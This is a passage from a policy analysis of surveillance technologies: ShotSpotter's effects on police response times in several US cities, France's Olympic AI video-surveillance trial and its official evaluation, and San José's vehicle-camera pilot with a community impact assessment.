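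The City Controller also concluded that alerts were slightly more "productive" than calls, counting 63% of alerts and 61% of calls as productive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the largest productive category was "no report needed", which made up 45% of alerts and 45% of calls. Officers filed a report after 16% of alerts and 14% of calls.

Calls to 911 about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024. Gunshot injuries stayed level, so some residents may have stopped calling because they assumed the sensors would pick up the shots. If so, police are losing witnesses who could describe what happened, and the sensors seem to uncover more gunfire than they do, because residents would have reported some of it without them.

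A 2026 study of Detroit found a similar drop. Weekly gunshot calls fell by 42% after the sensors arrived but began to rise again the following year. The study found no meaningful effect on police response times or on arrests for shootings. These results are summarised in *ShotSpotter Fails on Its Own Claims*, a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School that opposes the system.

Pittsburgh has spent $8.1 million on the system since 2018, not counting the time officers spend on alerts. The council authorised the contract until the end of 2025.

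### Difference-in-differences, step by step

None of these audits could show whether alerts delay help for other people. A difference-in-differences analysis could measure this. Durham's evaluators used that method to estimate how much sooner officers arrived.

Suppose a city installs sensors in its East district but not in its West district. It measures the average time between an emergency call and the arrival of police:

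| District | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| East, with sensors | 10 minutes | 13 minutes | +3 minutes |
| West, without sensors | 12 minutes | 13 minutes | +1 minute |

Difference-in-differences subtracts West's change from East's three-minute increase, which leaves an estimated effect of two minutes. East's increase alone includes anything that slowed the whole city. Comparing the districts only after installation would show no difference, because both take 13 minutes, and would ignore the fact that East used to be faster.

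The calculation makes a parallel trends assumption, that East would also have slowed by one minute without the sensors, from 10 to 11. If a rise in shootings would have slowed East by two minutes anyway, the sensors added only one. Researchers can't observe how East would have changed without the sensors, but they can check whether the two districts' times rose and fell together in the months before installation.

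When a city installs sensors in different districts at different times, a single local event is less likely to explain the result. But a staggered rollout can bias a simple analysis. Suppose West gets sensors a year after East, and West's delay then grows by one minute while East's grows by another two. An analyst who uses East as the comparison would subtract two from one and conclude that the sensors made West a minute faster. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing each district only with those that don't yet have sensors.

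### Longer waits for other emergencies in Chicago

Chicago added sensors to 12 districts between January 2017 and May 2018, starting with those that had the most gun violence. Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, used this rollout to study about 3.6 million of the city's most urgent 911 calls from 2016 to 2022. They obtained the police records through freedom of information requests.

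Once all 12 districts had sensors, Chicago police went to about 70 alerts a day. Each alert kept about three officers at the scene for around 20 minutes, which adds up to roughly 75 officer-hours a day. The city gives alerts the same priority as its most urgent 911 calls, and the same officers respond to both.

After a district received sensors, dispatchers took about a minute longer to find an available officer for a 911 call, a 23% increase. Officers arrived almost two minutes later, a 13% increase on an average of nearly 13 minutes. The chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9%. Since about 3% of calls led to an arrest, this means two or three fewer arrests per thousand calls. The decline in arrests came from calls unrelated to guns. The version published in the *Journal of Human Resources* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) reports almost the same figures (22%, 13% and 9%) specifically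 for calls unrelated to gunfire.

The delays were longest when officers were busiest. On days when a district had fewer officer-hours than usual, arrival times rose by 17%, compared with 8% on better-staffed days. From 7 a.m. to 3 p.m., when alerts are least common, the increase was close to zero. In districts that already had sensors, each additional daily alert was associated with an eight-second increase in average arrival time. Together, these patterns are hard to explain by anything other than the alerts.

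Police also took 69 seconds longer to reach emergency medical calls. Ambulance crews in Chicago must wait for police if a scene might be dangerous, so some patients may have waited longer for treatment. Topper and Ferrazares did not measure whether any delays harmed patients.

The estimates depend on several assumptions. One is that districts with and without sensors were on similar trends, and they appear to have been in the year before installation. Another is that no other policy caused the delays. This second assumption is a concern because Chicago opened new police analysis centres in many of the same districts, on average within 73 days of installing the sensors. Controlling for the centres' opening dates did not change the findings.

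Arrival times are missing for about 45% of the calls, probably because officers did not report them, so the dispatch estimate is more reliable than the arrival estimate. The comparison also covers only 22 districts. When the researchers left out the ten that never received sensors, the estimated delays were still positive but no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, so the findings rely partly on comparisons with less violent districts.

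The evidence for a delay is still fairly strong, but it doesn't settle whether the system is worth having. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, gun arrests or solved gun crimes, but they could not fully measure what officers achieved by responding to alerts. They take no position for or against the system. They roughly estimate that Chicago would have needed 36% more officers to offset the delay in arrivals.

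Mares and colleagues reject the claim that alerts overload the police response, citing their own results from St. Louis. However, they measured only responses to gunfire, not whether people with other emergencies waited longer. Even for gunfire, travel times rose by almost four minutes after the newest zone began operating, and dispatch times by nearly nine, though the dispatch result is statistically uncertain. Officers offset these delays by spending less time investigating. The evaluators attribute the slower dispatch to alerts that arrive at night, when few officers are on duty.

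St. Louis gives alerts a lower priority than calls about someone being shot. This probably protects some callers, but officers respond to the alerts later. When a city does not have enough officers, it has to decide who waits, and it should include that decision in its evaluation.

### What changed when Chicago switched the sensors off

In November 2020, Chicago's police asked to extend the contract, and the city agreed the next month, eight months before the Inspector General published any findings. The contract ended in September 2024. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) lists Chicago among the cities without an active contract when its researchers recorded police radio.

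The shutdown also made it possible to test the effect of removing the sensors. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that police responses to the most urgent calls became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. But the project compared the six months before the shutdown, mostly summer, with the six months after it, mostly winter. Chicago's urgent calls are seasonal, as City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* points out, so police would probably have responded faster in winter anyway.

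SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* makes the same objection and lists the monthly gap in response times between areas with and without sensors. Responses in the sensor areas averaged 0.7 minutes slower than elsewhere from March to August 2024 and about 1.7 minutes faster from October to February. The difference-in-differences estimate of the improvement is therefore 2.4 minutes, not 4.2.

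Even that estimate may be too high. If response times always improve more in winter in areas with more summer violence, the estimate includes this seasonal change as well as any effect of the shutdown. Comparing the winter after the shutdown with the previous winter would help to separate the two. For now, the shutdown is weak evidence that sensors cause delays, and the study of the rollout is much stronger evidence.

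### Stops in places with frequent alerts

Alerts can also affect people who happen to be nearby. The Chicago Office of Inspector General matched 1,056 alerts, or 2.1% of the total, to written reports of police stops. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts. They patted someone down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The count omits some stops because officers did not record the alert's number or did not file a report.

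Some officers also treated an area's history of alerts as a reason for suspicion. The Inspector General's staff found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned the system but did not match a specific alert. They read 72 of these, and in ten, officers cited frequent alerts in the area to help justify a stop or a search. One of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who was carrying a loaded gun and ran from officers. In another case, a man swore at officers and had a heavy object in his pocket. The officers cited the area's alerts and gang activity, patted him down and found no weapon.

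If the sample was typical, about 190 of the 1,366 reports contained similar reasoning. This estimate is rough because the staff chose one report per district per quarter, regardless of how many each district had filed. The sample shows that more than one officer used this reasoning, but not how common it was across all of Chicago's stops.

US law allows officers to consider whether an area has a lot of crime when deciding whether to stop someone, though being in such an area is not sufficient grounds for a stop. If officers use gunshot alerts to judge how much crime an area has, false alerts can make everyone in a neighbourhood look more suspicious. A resident would struggle to challenge this, because the officer would be relying on hundreds of past alerts that nobody confirmed.

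*I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* offers some evidence against the broader charge of over-policing. It reports faster responses to gunfire and no increase in police enforcement compared with 911 calls. But alerts roughly doubled the number of gunfire reports that Chicago's officers had to answer urgently, so total stops could still have risen. Comparing individual alerts with calls would also miss stops that officers based on an area's reputation.

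### Who lives near the sensors

Goodwin, a critic of the technology, writes that Chicago's sensors covered more than 80% of the city's Black residents and more than 70% of its Latino residents. Supporters reply that the sensors are placed where gun violence occurs. VerBruggen (2025) notes in a report for the Manhattan Institute that the city buying the system picks the coverage area, so the company does not make this choice alone.

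New York's auditors checked shooting records and found it broadly true, with exceptions, that the police had put the first sensors where shootings were most common. Those sensors went into 14 precincts in Brooklyn and the Bronx. Five of these precincts each had between 21 and 37 confirmed shootings in 2014, while five precincts without sensors each had between 38 and 59. The police said they had drawn the sensor zones around clusters of shootings rather than along precinct boundaries. The auditors could not fully check this because the police did not know exactly where the sensors were. The city extended the system to the five omitted precincts between 2016 and 2018.

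In St. Louis, sensors cover about 15% of the city's land but 40% of its gun homicides. Around three-quarters of gun-crime victims in the newest zone are Black, well above their share of the zone's population. Mares and colleagues argue that any sensible plan for reducing shootings there would concentrate both its risks and its potential benefits on Black residents.

This is a good argument against spreading sensors evenly across a city, since people in quiet districts would gain little from them. But it justifies the placement only if the sensors help the people who live near them, and the evidence for that is mixed. Police in several cities reach gunfire sooner and learn of some shootings that nobody reported. In St. Louis's newest zone, assaults involving guns fell by about 40% relative to a nearby area, but there were only about six months of data, and the result for outdoor assaults alone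 was not statistically significant. Years of data from Chicago showed no clear fall in gun victims.

Topper and Ferrazares found no sign that response times worsened in districts next to those with sensors, probably because officers rarely take calls outside their own district. The people who waited longer after calling 911 about a burglary or a medical emergency therefore lived mostly in the districts that the sensors were supposed to protect. A city that wants to justify where it places sensors should publish each district's response times for all emergencies and its number of shootings.

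## Paris and Cannes: an official committee evaluates AI video surveillance

France tested AI video surveillance around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and the law that authorised the trial required an evaluation of it. The software analysed live camera footage and alerted staff to events such as a person on the railway tracks or an abandoned bag.

The Paris police, the national railway (SNCF), the Paris metro operator (RATP) and the city of Cannes used the software at about 30 events. They ran it on about 800 cameras in some 70 places, at a cost of about €0.9 million. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found uneven detection and very few interventions. Parliament has since extended the trial twice, and it can now run until 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net,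 a digital rights group that campaigns against the technology.

### What the 2023 law allowed

Several French cities had bought this kind of software before 2023, and both transport operators had run programmes to develop it. In 2022 the data protection authority, the CNIL, argued that automatic detection of suspicious behaviour changed the nature of street surveillance, and that only a specific law could authorise such detection.

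The law of 19 May 2023 allowed a trial until 31 March 2025. Its only permitted purpose was to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. A decree then listed eight things the software could look for:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- people or vehicles going the wrong way
- people or vehicles in a prohibited or sensitive area
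- a person on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- excessive crowd density
- fires

The law banned all biometric identification, including facial recognition, which London's police have tested. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about a person, so someone had to check the images first. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use and could do so for up to a month at a time. Operators normally had to inform the public beforehand. People could ask for footage of themselves but had no right to object to the analysis.

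To set up a camera, staff drew a zone on its image, chose which events to detect there and set the thresholds. A crowd alert, for example, might require more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. When the software detected an event, it sent staff the camera number, the time and the event type. At the metro, staff in a separate room checked the images and told the security control room about cases that seemed important. The control room then decided whether to send anyone.

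### Thirteen independent members and ten users

Christian Vigouroux chaired the evaluation committee. Its 13 independent members were four members of parliament, two data protection specialists, two technologists, four experts on civil liberties and a mayor whose town had not taken part. The ten others represented the organisations that used or oversaw the software, including the police, the railway, the metro and Cannes. One of them also chaired the steering committee that ran the trial. Only the independent members gave a view on how well the public had been informed and what it thought.

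Committee members visited control rooms before, during and after the Olympics, and interviewed staff, suppliers and critics. They had better access than outside researchers usually get. But they depended on the operators for figures, and each operator devised its own indicators. Early in the Olympics, the Paris police did not tell the committee in time about some sites, including the Palace of Versailles.

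The committee settled its protocol on 25 July 2024, the day before the opening ceremony and three months after the first live use. The protocol listed indicators such as false alerts, interventions and public perception, which the committee had chosen after discussion with the users. In its conclusions, the committee did not compare the results with any minimum standard. It said that whether to abandon the system, extend it or make it permanent was a political choice outside its remit. This division of labour is defensible, but it left Parliament free to decide afterwards what would count as success.

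The trial also tested software from only two companies. The police, the railway and the metro all used Wintics, and Cannes used Videtics. A third company won a contract for regions where nobody ran a trial. The committee reports no comparison with similar stations that lacked the software, so it could not estimate how many incidents staff would have noticed anyway. That number was probably high during the Olympics, when exceptional numbers of police, soldiers and volunteers were at the venues.

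### Thousands of alerts and few interventions

The metro operator's figures for the Olympics are the most complete:

| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Operationally relevant | Operational yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 79% | 11 | 0.7% |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 22% | 2 | 1.0% |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 88% | 1 | 0.3% |
| Total | 1,569 | 516 | 75% | 14 | 0.7% |

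Three-quarters of the alerts were correct, but only 14 of 2,085 were relevant enough for staff to pass to the control room. Crowd density alerts had the highest precision and the lowest yield. According to the committee, their yield was low because dense crowds form where staff are already present, such as at venue exits, so staff rarely learn anything new from an alert.

The yield depends on which count is used. The Comité d'évaluation once compares the 14 referrals with 1,569 alerts, a total that excludes false alerts and raises the yield to 0.9%. Elsewhere it reports that metro staff referred 62 cases to the control room, only some of which led to an intervention. The metro operator describes all 62 as operational interventions. Staff referred 14 cases during the Olympics and seven during the Paralympics, so the other 41 must come from other events or a different way of counting. Even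 if all 62 had occurred during the Olympics, the yield would have been only 3%.

The railway received 989 alerts during the Olympics and intervened three times, each time because of an intrusion. One alert revealed a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. An accident could have killed the person and stopped trains to London for hours. A railway might reasonably accept hundreds of unhelpful alerts for one that reveals such a danger, since checking a camera takes much less effort than driving to a suspected gunshot.

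The Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers had not yet made the software part of their work. They reported 431 detections during the Paralympics, 401 of them for crowd density, and said 55 had led the control room to act. Yet the committee credits the software with only one intervention by the Paris police. Most of the 55 actions were probably minor. The police figures also include no intrusions, although the committee saw intrusion detection in use at the rowing venue, Vaires-sur-Marne, during the Paralympics.

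Vaires-sur-Marne was also where the committee saw the clearest benefit for the police. The software monitored a large uninhabited area with no permanent patrols, and officers on bicycles could get there fairly quickly. Wind-blown branches, animals and insects set off many false alerts. The committee concluded that the software is most useful where the police have too few officers to watch an area but enough to respond.

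In Cannes, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms during the film festival in May 2024, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Over the festival's 13 days, that is about two alarms a minute, day and night, for the one officer on each shift. Officers dealt with 25,639 of them but not the other 11,555, almost a third. A legal requirement for human checking can therefore fail in practice, because some alarms get no review and an officer with 30 seconds per alarm can't examine much.

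Results were better at three later events in Cannes, after staff chose more suitable cameras and raised the alert thresholds. Officers went to the scene for only one alert, at the Christmas market, where they found a blunt sword that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

The other uses gave weaker results. Operators set the thresholds for crowd movements so high that they received almost no alerts. Only Cannes tested weapon detection. The software there reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers were carrying. It later detected soldiers' rifles, but also toy pistols. Fire detection responded to car headlights and illuminated signs, and the software for detecting fallen people once classified the pavement as a person.

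### Technical and operational false alerts

A technical false alert is a mistake by the software, such as classifying a puddle as an abandoned bag. An operational false alert occurs when the software correctly detects something it was set to detect, but the event doesn't matter to staff, such as a maintenance worker being in a closed tunnel.

The difference had a large effect on the railway's results for abandoned objects during the Olympics:

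| What caused the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not an abandoned object (technical false alert) | 168 | 62% |
| Cleaning equipment (operational false alert) | 81 | 30% |
| An object worth checking | 21 | 8% |
| Total | 270 | 100% |

Precision is 38% if detections of cleaning equipment count as correct and 8% if they don't. The first figure is more useful to an engineer improving the software, and the second to a manager deciding whether staff should use it.

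Some cases are hard to classify. If the software flags a suitcase that stands alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the camera's view, it has followed its settings, and an operator may still want to check. The railway treated objects with hidden contents, such as luggage and opaque rubbish bags, as relevant, but not buckets or brooms. Another transport operator could use different criteria and report a different precision for the same software.

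Better training data or lower cameras can reduce technical false alerts, while operational false alerts call for better settings, such as a smaller zone or a pause while cleaners are at work. Railway staff wanted to switch off cameras that produced repeated false alerts, but they could do so only when an interior ministry official was present.

Repeated alerts also distort the figures. The metro operator allowed a new alert from the same camera and zone every 30 seconds. Operators confirmed that the people detected included their own staff, and one worker who stayed in a tunnel for ten minutes could have produced about 20 "correct" intrusion alerts. The 1,222 correct alerts may therefore represent far fewer intrusions.

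At least one of the reported totals also seems to be wrong. The railway said that more than 80% of its Olympic alerts were correct. Across all six events in its operational figures, it counted 893 intrusion alerts, including 714 at the Olympics, and 233 of the 893 were false. Even if all 179 intrusion alerts at the other events were false, at least 54 of the Olympic ones were too. Adding the 168 false object alerts gives at least 222 false alerts out of 989, so at most 78% were correct.

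### Why the trial rarely measured missed events

To count missed events, somebody has to watch the same footage and record what the software fails to report. The committee repeatedly asked operators to do this for a sample of footage, but only some did, and only occasionally. The operators cited a lack of time and staff. The committee accepted this explanation for events such as crowd movements, but was less convinced by it for simpler events.

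Detecting intrusions at Vaires-sur-Marne was one of the simpler cases. During a visit, committee members learned that the software had detected two police patrols in the restricted area. They asked whether any other patrols had been there that day. The police had not checked, but then confirmed that there had been only two. Comparing detections with actual patrols is the right kind of test, but two patrols are too few to measure recall reliably.

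The railway compared the software's alerts with incident reports and found no reported incident that the software should have detected but missed. It also examined the overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, which none of the cameras set to measure crowd density could have seen. This might not count as a software error, but passengers had no more protection than if the software had missed the crowd. Durham's evaluation had a similar difficulty with indoor shootings.

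The committee would have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag or entering a closed area. The metro operator considered testing crowd detection with its own employees in a closed station, but decided against it because it was unsure whether the law allowed this. The safeguards that limited surveillance of the public may therefore have prevented a test that involved only employees. A future law could explicitly permit staged tests with volunteers.

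Recall matters all the more because operators had raised some thresholds to avoid overwhelming their staff. The railway reported 100% precision for crowd density during the Olympics, but from only five alerts. A threshold that produces so few alerts in several weeks may also miss many dangerous crowds.

A national laboratory had tested competing products on prepared footage before the state chose its suppliers. The Comité d'évaluation found that results differed in real conditions. Staff had adjusted the cameras in good weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics forced them to turn some off temporarily. Detection was also much worse at night, when most intrusions onto the tracks occur.

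### Whether staff should see what triggered an alert

When the software flagged an abandoned object, the alert identified the camera but did not mark the object on the image. The software could mark objects during set-up but not in live use, so operators had to search the picture and sometimes the footage from nearby cameras.

The metro operator would have liked the software to mark the person or object that triggered an alert. This could save time and would help staff understand mistakes. If a box appears around a puddle, staff can dismiss the alert at once.

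The railway preferred its staff to examine the whole image without being influenced by the software. Cannes' police also stressed that officers should keep watching actively. France's human rights commission had warned of automation bias. A box around a seated man might lead an operator to look for something suspicious about him and overlook the rest of the scene. But some railway staff struggled to tell what had caused an alert.

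Both positions are plausible, and nobody tested them. An operator could show the boxes for a random half of alerts and compare how quickly and accurately staff respond with and without them. It could also reveal the box only after staff have made their own judgement, which would probably preserve most of their independence but take longer.

The case for storing the information is stronger. The railway's system did not record which part of the image had triggered an alert, so an auditor would have to guess what the software had reacted to. When railway security staff reported a person for entering a closed tunnel, the official record named the operator who had seen the offence but did not mention the software. The railway reasoned that a human had made the detection. But the person might never learn that an algorithm had drawn attention to them, and so would have no reason to question it.

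Human review also depends on training. Metro staff received about an hour of training on the software and some on data protection. The railway added a two-hour ethics module on its own initiative. Paris police officers received no specific training on ethics or civil liberties for the trial, because the police thought their basic training covered these subjects.

### No evidence of discrimination, but no error rates by group

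The committee found no case in which an operator had used the software in a discriminatory way. It based this conclusion mainly on where operators had used the software and on their own accounts. They had chosen stations near large events or where several lines meet, and the committee saw no link between the choice of stations and the kinds of passengers who used them. The operators also denied any bias in how they set up the cameras.

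This is reasonable evidence against deliberate targeting. Software in fairly chosen stations can still make more mistakes about some passengers than others, and the committee reports no error rates by age, sex, ethnicity, disability or housing status. The law required representative training data and measures to prevent bias, so the state had good reason to ask for these figures.

The committee had reason to look for unequal errors because the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still as abandoned objects. The committee noted that these included homeless people. The railway attributed 94 of its 168 false object alerts to station furniture and 35 to causes such as reflections and puddles. The other 39 had different causes, which may have included people.

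Even if the software made this mistake equally often for everyone who sat still, homeless people would be affected more because they may spend many hours in a station. The harm during the trial was probably small, because staff normally looked at the image before sending anyone and rarely sent anyone. But the software could still draw their attention to the same people repeatedly, and the consequences could be worse if an operator used it to clear people out of stations. The committee warned that misuse of the software could expose homeless people to more targeting.

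The Défenseure des droits, France's rights ombudsman, raised a related concern that the software might classify disabled people's equipment as a prohibited object. She accepted that restricting the trial to a short list of events reduced the risk of discrimination, but she questioned how free staff really are to disagree with an alert.

Reviewers could measure these errors without facial recognition. They could take a random sample of object alerts and record how many showed a person, and whether that person appeared to be sleeping rough or using a wheelchair. At the metro they would have to do this every day, because the operator deleted the trial footage after 24 hours. Volunteers could also sit in front of the cameras for equal periods, with and without luggage or mobility aids, to test whether the software flags some of them more often.

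### Broad support from a public that knew little

The committee commissioned an online survey of 1,005 people, representative of the French population, in December 2024. Among respondents, 81% favoured AI cameras that spot risky situations without recognising individuals, and 76% favoured cameras that recognise a particular person or identify some of their physical characteristics.

Most respondents also thought that AI cameras would make general surveillance seem normal (62%), that someone might misuse them (59%) and that they could lead to discrimination (54%). When asked about priorities for public safety, 38% chose more police on the streets and only 18% chose investment in AI video.

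The survey measured support for a general idea more than acceptance of this trial. Although 61% of respondents had heard of the trial, only one in five said they knew exactly what it was. The small gap between 81% and 76% suggests that the ban on identifying people, a central safeguard in the law, made little difference to most respondents' support.

The committee also held three focus groups of two and a half hours each. Most participants accepted surveillance in public places, often saying they had nothing to hide. Many associated the trial with facial recognition, which the law had banned. Two of the groups met in Marseille, where the trial did not take place, so those groups could not show how people felt about being monitored in the trial. However, students from Sciences Po, a Paris university, interviewed 40 railway passengers during the early tests. The passengers knew little about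 their data rights and struggled to tell the software apart from facial recognition.

Small posters may be one reason for the confusion. The railway put up 150 in A3 or A4, and the Paris police put up 40 in A3. Committee members often found that even people who knew about the trial did not notice the posters. The posters used the phrase "augmented video protection", which the committee considered unclear. Cannes used larger, motorway-style signs, but had to pay for new ones when the dates changed.

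During the Olympics, only 32 people visited the railway's web page about the trial, and nobody asked the railway for information or for their footage. The Comité d'évaluation suggests that people either did not see the posters or saw them and were not concerned enough to find out more. The first explanation seems at least as likely as the second, so the low response is not good evidence of consent. A short exit survey at a few stations could have asked passengers whether they had noticed a poster and what they thought it meant.

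During the trial, the railway received 11 requests from people exercising their data rights and was able to satisfy three. Other applicants had not passed through a station in the trial or had not given enough detail for staff to find them. The metro received three requests, but none of the applicants had triggered an alert.

People could also go to court, but the authorities made that harder at the start of the Olympics by publishing an order late. The prefect signed the order on 25 July, authorising the Paris police to use the software, and published it five days later. The police blamed the delay on an internal failure at a very busy time. The ombudsman proposed that authorities publish such orders at least 48 hours before an event, so that people have time to challenge them.

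La Quadrature du Net told the committee that the Olympics were a pretext for introducing a technology the state already planned to keep. The group argued that people's silhouettes may count as biometric data, and that accepting this software would lead to more intrusive kinds, such as facial and emotion recognition. The ombudsman shared the concern that people would become used to surveillance, and asked whether it might discourage them from going to certain places.

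The committee considered, "at this stage", that detecting a silhouette was lawful because the software did not identify anyone. It found no evidence that the trial had discouraged people from moving around, and no evidence of a positive effect. It called for vigilance about the trial leading to more intrusive systems, but said that this would depend on future political choices. Critics worry that people will come to approve of surveillance as they get used to it, so high approval in a survey does not answer their objection either.

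### How a trial that should have ended in 2025 reached 2030

In February 2025, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025) assessed the trial for the Senate's law committee. It found the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and recommended extending the trial. In support, it cited the users' unanimous interest in the technology and the evaluation committee's finding that the trial had not infringed civil liberties.

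Parliament first extended the trial to 2027, citing the 2030 Winter Olympics in France. The RIPOST law, a broad security law that the Constitutional Council largely upheld in the summer of 2026, then extended it to 2030. La Quadrature du Net reports that the law covers not only events but also the surroundings of buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, whether permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. A minister will decide which buildings qualify. Each permit can last three months, and the authorities can renew it while the threat continues, so some places could have the software almost permanently.

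These changes match what users had told the evaluation committee they wanted. The Paris police had asked to use the software in everyday work, and metro staff had asked for permanent authorisation in certain areas. The committee's findings also give some support for the longer permits, because results improved when staff had more time to adjust the cameras.

Some of the people who would decide the trial's future had taken a position before the evaluation was finished. Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, sat on the evaluation committee as a user. In September 2024, four months before the committee reported, he told members of parliament that he strongly favoured renewing the trial and would push for it. He was interior minister by the time the RIPOST law passed.

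The evaluation seems to have shaped the argument for the first extension. Dumont and de La Gontrie treated the weak results as a reason to continue testing and the favourable legal findings as a sign that it was safe to do so. If strong results would have led to permanent use and weak results led to more testing, it is hard to see what result would have ended the trial.

There is still a reasonable case for continuing the trial. Most deployments lasted only two or three days, police numbers during the Olympics were abnormal, and nearly all the evidence came from one product. A longer trial could correct these problems if it included comparison sites, counts of missed events and a result that would end it. Dumont and de La Gontrie themselves called for a stronger and clearer evaluation. But in September 2026, after the second extension had become law, La Quadrature du Net was still asking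 whether the evaluation committee would continue.

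## San José: road cameras and an impact assessment with community groups

San José, California, began testing cameras on city vehicles in December 2023, hoping to find potholes, dumped rubbish and other street problems before residents reported them. At first the city also wanted to detect tents and vehicles that homeless people were living in, but it moved away from these targets after a newspaper article caused an outcry. San José worked with Data & Society, a research institute, to hear from community groups while the pilot was still running, whereas the French committee surveyed the public near the end of its trial.

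### Six targets and a car with cameras

The City of San José's planning document *Detecting Road Issues and Debris in San José* lists six things to detect: illegal dumping, graffiti, potholes, parking violations, tent encampments and lived-in vehicles. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) trace the pilot to July 2023, when the council told staff to find out whether cameras could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking limit. Young and Kneese both worked on Data & Society's assessment of the pilot.

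By April 2024, a city-owned Toyota with half a dozen cameras had made three trips through South San José, according to The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024). Four companies ran the footage through their own software to work out whether people were living in the parked cars and motorhomes. Filming continued until July, mostly in Council District 10.

The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment*, which the city updated in April 2024, sets out the pilot's rules. The city could not use the footage to identify anyone, investigate immigration status or actively monitor people for law enforcement, and it had to blur or delete identifying details within a month. But police could ask for footage the city had already stored. The rules permitted the detection of abandoned vehicles and parking violations but did not mention tents or lived-in vehicles,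 so a resident who read only that page would not have learned that the companies were looking for them.

### What "97% accuracy" meant

The city's headline result, in the City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), was that the software identified potholes with 97% accuracy and rubbish with 88%. A federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adds the results that the city left out of its announcement:

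| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% "true positive rate" |
| Trash and debris | 88% accurate |
| Recreational vehicles | 70% accurate |
| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% accurate |
| 72-hour parking violations | Unreliable, because the software lost track of vehicles that moved slightly |

City staff produced the ground truth by reviewing the test footage and comparing it with the software's output, which is better than relying on the companies' own figures. But staff could only label what the cameras had filmed, so a pothole under a parked car, or on a street the Toyota never drove down, would not count as a miss.

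"True positive rate" usually means recall. If the city used it that way, the software found 97% of the potholes visible in the footage, but it may also have flagged many places with nothing to repair. The other percentages are even harder to interpret, because "accurate" could mean recall, precision or the share of all judgements that were right.

Neither the announcement nor the federal summary makes clear whether 97% was the best company's score or an average of several, and neither gives the number of images or potholes. If staff checked 33 potholes and the software found 32, its true recall could plausibly be from about 85% to more than 99%. If it found 970 of 1,000, the range would be about 96% to 98%. The figure for lived-in vehicles is exactly one in eight, so it may be based on very few vehicles.

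The consequences of an error also differ between targets. A false pothole alert wastes a crew's trip. If the software mistakes a parked motorhome for someone's home, or the reverse, the city may send an enforcement officer to the wrong vehicle or fail to offer help to a person who needs it. The U.S. Department of Transportation mentions concerns that the software could misidentify encampments when looking for trash. This could happen even if the city removed encampments from the list of targets, since a tent surrounded by belongings could trigger a trash alert. The city could test for this by checking how many trash alerts showed somebody's shelter.

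### How the community assessment worked

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of a system's likely effects on people, done before or during deployment. It often involves testing how well the software performs for different demographic groups. Data & Society wanted a method that a city without a large technical team could use, so it based its method on conversations with people the system might affect. It tested the method in three trials, starting with San José.

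Data & Society's *Start Here*, a guide that came out of this work, advises cities to begin while they are still defining the problem, because a project's budget and scope become harder to change later. A city should plan two 90-minute sessions for each community organisation, with interpreters, childcare and an accessible meeting place. It should also give participants gift cards, pay the organisation a fee, and have someone answer residents' questions after the sessions end.

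The opening session mostly teaches participants what AI is and how it works, with experts there to answer questions. According to the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Session 2 Run of Show*, the organisers try to explain the system without determining in advance what participants will worry about. This is sensible, because people who have just seen a list of risks may repeat it. The concerns participants raise then become priorities for the city to investigate, measure and reduce.

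The method does not measure a system's effects, as the guide acknowledges. It can reveal that residents fear a system will lead to more towing, but not how many vehicles the city would tow. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains that the team had come to think of its work as "impact engagement" rather than impact assessment.

Most of the San José residents whose concerns the assessors heard worked for immigrant rights. The city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not say how many people took part, or whether any were living in vehicles. That is a weakness in an assessment of software meant to detect people who live in vehicles, though advocates may know much about how the city treats them.

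Many participants feared that the city would use the software to penalise homeless people rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, public safety or access to services. They had good reason to ask, because officials told The Star that they hoped the pilot would connect people with shelter and services, but the council had originally been interested in parking enforcement. Participants also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which better software would not fix.

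The city's own account of its public engagement is more favourable. Chelsea Palacio, a public information officer for San José, said at a federal event in July 2024 that engagement had increased trust (GSA, *Open Government in Action*, 2024). She credited translation and partnerships with trusted non-profits, and said the city still needed to address childcare and meeting times. GSA's summary of the event includes no survey results to support the claim about trust.

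### A newspaper article and a change of targets

In 2024, while the assessment was under way, Todd Feathers reported on The Guardian's front page that San José was training software to recognise tents and lived-in vehicles. He described the project as the first of its kind in the country. The Tech Equity Collaborative, an advocacy group based in Oakland, called the pilot dystopian. City staff told another news outlet that they would reassess the project, and the city then shifted its focus from lived-in vehicles and encampments to road safety.

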